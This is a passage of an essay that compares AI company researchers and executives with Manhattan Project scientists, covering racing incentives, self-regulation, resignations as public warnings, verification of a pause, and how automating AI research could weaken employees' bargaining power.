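The people who fear the technology have more authority over it than the nuclear scientists did. Franck and Szilard had to persuade a government that owned the bomb, while Amodei runs a company and can delay a model himself. He therefore avoids many of the obstacles that defeated the scientists in 1945, but running a company also gives cautious people a stake in winning the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic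 was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

Frisch and Peierls feared, during a world war, that Hitler would be the only one with the bomb. Several companies are now racing to build AI, and a victory by a rival American company would be much less frightening, so racing to prevent it can justify much less risk. Zarkesh suspects that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because trusting them more would make its own acceleration harder to defend on safety grounds. The American companies also share a government that could bind them all, whereas no authority could bind both the United States and the Soviet Union. The comparison with the 1940s fits competition with China better, and Amodei relies on it when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

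One company's withdrawal also matters less when more companies are competing. If Anthropic closed, its customers and many of its researchers could go to OpenAI or Google. Germany's rivals gained a great deal from the scientists who emigrated.

A researcher who leaves an AI company today can reach the public in a way that hardly any Manhattan Project scientist could before Hiroshima. Rotblat had to keep quiet about why he left Los Alamos, whereas Coxon's post received more than 115 million views within about a day. AI researchers can still lose shares or be dismissed for speaking out. Saunders recalls that OpenAI once made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars, though it later retreated under pressure.

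The Army could keep the bomb secret until it was ready to use it, but AI companies sell their models at every stage of the technology's development. Customers can discover faults early, and a company can lose business if its models misbehave. Sales also fund the race, and they expose the technology to rivals, who can learn from a model's answers without stealing its design. A lead in AI may therefore be even harder to protect than the American lead in bomb design was.

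American companies can test each other's released models, so they are unlikely to make the Allies' mistake of racing a rival that has barely started. Saunders warns that they can't be as confident about China, and that governments and companies need evidence about actual data centers instead of guesses. Released models also reveal little about what a company is currently training. To agree on a pause, rivals need to know whether the others have stopped, which embedded evaluators could check and benchmarks can't show. Zarkesh sees OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, a closely guarded measure of how well they predict text, as a step in the same direction, because OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same.

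### What happens to leverage when AI does the research

Machines could not easily replace the physicists, but AI now does part of AI researchers' work. Calvin's list of criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes the claim that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business.

Calvin's figure suggests how refusing to work might become less effective, though it doesn't show that AI does a quarter of Anthropic's research, because AI can lead a task without doing all of it. Suppose a tenth of a company's researchers leave. Without AI, the rest would need about 11 percent longer to finish the same work. If agents could do 26 percent of the departed researchers' work, the delay would shrink to about 8 percent, and if agents could do 90 percent, to about 1 percent.

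This calculation assumes that the departing researchers had been doing work that agents could take over. If they had already handed all such work to agents, the company would lose only work that still needs people, and the delay would remain 11 percent. For now, automation may even make a few researchers more valuable, because each one directs more work. That would resemble Los Alamos, where a handful of implosion experts mattered more than thousands of other staff.

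The employees who signed the July letter wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, refusing to work will delay them very little, so employees who want to bargain for outside checks or a joint slowdown have reason to act together soon. Automation weakens public resignations less, because a resignation can draw attention to the danger even if the company loses little labor, as Coxon's departure from Anthropic did. But future employees can warn the public only if they still understand what the AI agents are doing.
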